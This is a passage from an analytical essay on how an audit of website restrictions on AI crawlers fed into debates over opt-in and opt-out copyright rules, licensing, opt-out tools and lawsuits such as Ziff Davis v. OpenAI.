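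Digital Content Next concludes that AI models will get worse as publishers withdraw, and that developers should therefore want better data governance and transparency. The audit makes this plausible, but the researchers never trained a model with and without the restricted sites, so they can't say how much quality a model would lose without them. The association doesn't use the audit's strongest evidence for publishers, the high rate of bans among large news sites. It mentions the mismatch between training data and what people ask chatbots, but leaves out how few of the sampled queries concerned news, a finding unfavorable to its members.

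Open Future, the think tank behind the 2024 template proposal, wants knowledge online to stay widely usable. Its post about the audit by Longpre and colleagues quotes the 28% figure and correctly explains that it refers to robots.txt restrictions on C4's most important sources. The post omits the 5% figure for C4 as a whole, which makes the restrictions look more widespread than they were. Its claim that there were virtually no restrictions a year earlier is roughly true of robots.txt, but most of the restrictions in terms of service were already in place.

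The first of Open Future's two conclusions is that the web needs standard opt-outs, which the organization had already argued for. It quotes the audit's proposal for a vocabulary of uses that would let a site admit crawlers only for search, only for non-commercial AI, or only for AI that credits its sources. A newspaper could also block crawlers while its stories are fresh.

The second criticism is that European researchers have less to fear than the audit suggests, because EU law gives research organisations a right to mine text and data that contracts can't override. This is a fair correction to a study written mostly from an American point of view. But the right doesn't help start-ups or independent developers, and it helps universities only if they can get the pages. If Common Crawl has obeyed a website's ban, researchers who rely on its archive can't mine the missing pages, even though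 they have the right to.

### Opt-in or opt-out

Publishers and open-knowledge advocates disagree most sharply about whether developers may train on a work when its rights holder has stated no preference. An opt-out rule allows this, while an opt-in rule requires developers to ask first. In December 2024, the UK government opened a consultation on copyright and AI in which it preferred an exception that would let rights holders opt out.

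Courtney Radsch's *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (Brookings, 2025) argues for opt-in. It uses the phrase "rapid crescendo of data restrictions" from the consent audit's abstract, but doesn't name the study or give any of its percentages. Radsch takes the restrictions as a sign that many people consider AI crawling unfair, illegal or undesirable. Some surely do, but her article also gives other motives, such as the cost of serving bots. It quotes a publisher who blocks AI companies until they agree to a licence, which makes that ban a negotiating position.

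The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, came to the opposite conclusion in 2025, supporting an opt-out provided that better standards replace robots.txt. The text of its report doesn't name the Initiative or use its figures, so any influence is hard to establish. But the institute shares the audit's main complaint, that site owners have to block crawlers by name even though they care about what the crawlers are for.

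The institute adds two problems that the audit couldn't measure. The first is that robots.txt applies to web addresses, not to copyrighted works. A song can have separate owners for the composition and the recording, and neither might control the site where someone posted a copy. The second is that, at the time of the report, a site could refuse the use of its pages for Google's Gemini chatbot but couldn't refuse AI summaries in search results without leaving Google Search. The audit's figure for bans on Google's AI crawler therefore doesn't show how many sites would have refused the summaries if they could.

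The institute is too confident in stating that new models will have respected updated robots.txt files, because it also describes developers using anonymous third-party scrapers to get around blocks.

The audit can't settle which default is fairer, but its figures show how much depends on the choice. Suppose a developer wanted to collect C4's websites again:

- If only a full ban in robots.txt counts as an opt-out, about 95% of the text remains available.
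- If restrictions in terms of service count too, roughly half remains. (This is a loose estimate, given how uncertain the terms-of-service figure is.)
- Under an opt-in rule, the developer starts with nothing except public-domain and already licensed text.

The format of a valid opt-out matters almost as much as the default. Open Future (2025) told the UK government that a rights holder should have to opt out expressly and in machine-readable form. That would exclude many refusals in terms of service, unless the law treats ordinary prose as machine-readable. The Tony Blair Institute opposes opt-outs in prose because software would interpret them slowly and inexactly. The audit lends this some support, since GPT-4o was wrong about roughly one in nine of the restrictions it flagged. Newer models would probably do better, but even a small error rate affects many rights holders when a developer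 crawls millions of sites.

IPTC (2025), which sets technical standards for news media, gave the consultation a good reason not to treat silence as consent: photographers and illustrators often can't edit robots.txt because they have no access to the server that hosts their pictures. IPTC and PLUS, an image-licensing group, recommended an opt-in. The 95% in the example above must include a good deal of work by people without that access, though the audit can't show how much.

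DECaDE, a research centre led by the University of Surrey, argued in 2025 that an opt-in would hurt universities and start-ups most, because they couldn't obtain enough permissions. It preferred an opt-out that distinguishes between uses, so that a creator could refuse generative AI and still appear in search results. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, said in *Copyright and AI* (2025) that opt-outs are technically difficult to implement.

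The audit had little visible part in this exchange. Neither DECaDE nor the Open Markets Institute's *Response to the UK Intellectual Property Office’s Consultation* (2025), a joint response with four media organisations, cites the Initiative. The *Response* cites Radsch's article in support of an opt-in, but it connects to the audit only through that article and includes none of the audit's numbers.

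Most of the 11,520 responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many followed template letters. In March 2026, the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced that an exception with an opt-out was no longer its preferred option. The government cited strong opposition, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' rules. The report's footnotes cite neither audit. The missing evidence was mostly economic, such as whether a change in the law would bring investment to Britain and how it would affect the licensing market, and neither audit measures those effects.

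### Licences and new opt-out tools

The government also decided not to intervene in licensing for now. Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) say in *From scraping to ethical sharing* that large publishers and AI companies had made more than 30 licensing agreements by the end of 2024. They wrote the report at Inria, the French computing research institute, for VIADUCT, a project on fairer ways to share data. The report is on the OECD's AI website but doesn't represent the OECD's position.

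Constantin and colleagues cite neither audit. Their bibliography includes an index of AI companies' transparency that Longpre co-wrote, but it has little to do with licences or crawler bans. They use a Reuters Institute study and press reports as evidence that websites are closing to crawlers.

They do confirm one of Longpre's concerns using a different method, with 25 interviews, two workshops and a literature review. Small AI developers can't afford the licences that large ones buy, and small publishers lack the lawyers and technical staff to sell them. The Open Markets Institute makes the same point and fears that the richest companies will sign exclusive deals. The Data Provenance Initiative had warned that small companies and research projects would struggle to license data they could no longer crawl. A site owner who bans crawlers to get a better price may therefore strengthen the few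 companies that can pay it.

In the VIADUCT report, Constantin and colleagues describe collections of open data as a "legal and risk-free alternative" to scraping. Such collections probably carry less risk, but the Initiative's 2023 audit found mislabelled licences, so a developer still has to check where the contents came from.

The report is more useful on opt-outs, where it rates a number of tools against four criteria. These are some of the results.

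| Tool | Covers all AI crawlers at once | Attaches to individual works | Could become a standard | Can state licence terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | No | No | Yes | No |
| Terms of service | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| TDMRep (a protocol for reserving mining rights) | Yes | Some file types | Yes | Yes |
| Really Simple Licensing (licence terms for crawlers) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C2PA (data about a file's origin, stored in the file) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
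| Do Not Train Registry (a list of opted-out media) | Yes | Media with a web address | No | No |

A site can ban every crawler with a single robots.txt rule, but that also bans search engines.

The ratings describe what each tool can express, so a tool with four yeses can still fail in practice. Social media platforms often strip the data that C2PA stores in a picture, and plain text has nowhere to store it. All of these tools work only if developers choose to obey them. The consent audit covered only robots.txt and terms of service, so it can't show whether site owners have adopted the newer tools.

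### The audits in court

Constantin and colleagues count more than 50 lawsuits by rights holders against AI developers. They discuss some of these cases, as do Brookings and the Tony Blair Institute, but none of the three mentions a complaint, expert report or ruling that relies on either audit. This is weak evidence that no such filing exists, since policy papers don't list every document in a case. But there are good reasons a plaintiff might not need the audits.

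A newspaper that sues an AI company for training on its articles has to show that the company copied them. If it also wants to show that it objected, it can produce its own robots.txt file or a dated archived copy. An average across 14,000 other domains doesn't help prove either point. The audit would be more relevant to broader questions, such as how unlicensed training affects public access, the issue on which the US Copyright Office cited it.

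US courts have also given robots.txt little legal force by itself. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, a publisher argued that OpenAI had ignored its robots.txt files and so broken the law against circumventing technical controls on access. A federal court in New York dismissed that claim in December 2025, reasoning that the file is a request to crawlers to stay away and doesn't control access. The court didn't decide whether OpenAI had infringed the publisher's copyright by copying its articles.

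Two common objections to using the audit as legal evidence are correct. The first is that robots.txt is not a licence. A newspaper keeps its full copyright even if it has never edited the file, and leaving the file unedited gives crawlers no permission. The second is that blocking a crawler is not a copyright claim. A library can block crawlers from scans of Victorian novels without owning any rights in the text. A court therefore can't use the audit's percentages to determine how much of C4 infringes copyright, and the researchers never said it could.

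The same ban may matter much more in the EU, where a robots.txt file could determine whether the text and data mining exception covers a commercial developer's copying. UK law is less clear. DECaDE suggests that ignoring a machine-readable opt-out might count as circumventing a technical protection, which can be a crime. In its example, a developer ignores a hobby photographer's opt-out. She would probably get almost no compensation, because she lost almost no money, but in theory she could force the developer to withdraw and retrain the whole model. DECaDE considers this a bad result for both sides and recommends penalties that rise with the scale of the abuse.

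How a developer got its copies can matter in the United States too. In a 2025 case that Constantin and colleagues describe, a court found Anthropic's training on books to be fair use but held the company at fault for using pirated copies. The ruling would be hard to apply to scraping that ignores robots.txt, because a page anyone can read for free is very different from a pirated book.

### Changes since April 2024

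The audit's data ends in April 2024, and newer figures mostly concern crawler traffic. Constantin and colleagues cite measurements by Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, which put bots at over 30% of web traffic in 2025. OpenAI's GPTBot alone accounted for 30% of the crawling by AI bots. Restrictions have continued to spread in at least some places. The social network X changed its terms in June 2025 to forbid AI training on its posts. The traffic figures don't update the audit's count of restricted text, and it would be a mistake to quote its 28% or 5% as current.

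Blocking AI crawlers can now affect more than training, because many AI systems also fetch pages to answer users' questions. Cloudflare's review of 2025, which the UK government cites, found that this kind of crawling grew more than 15-fold during the year. A site that blocks all AI crawlers may disappear from chatbots' answers, which bring a growing share of visitors. Some owners who object to training may therefore leave their sites open, so a new audit would have to separate the two kinds of crawler to understand what owners wanted.

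An updated audit would need to cover more companies. The original tracked seven organisations, and the Tony Blair Institute points to newer competitors such as China's DeepSeek. A site that listed the known AI crawlers in its robots.txt file in early 2024 and hasn't updated it since still bans GPTBot, but it doesn't ban crawlers that have appeared under new names.
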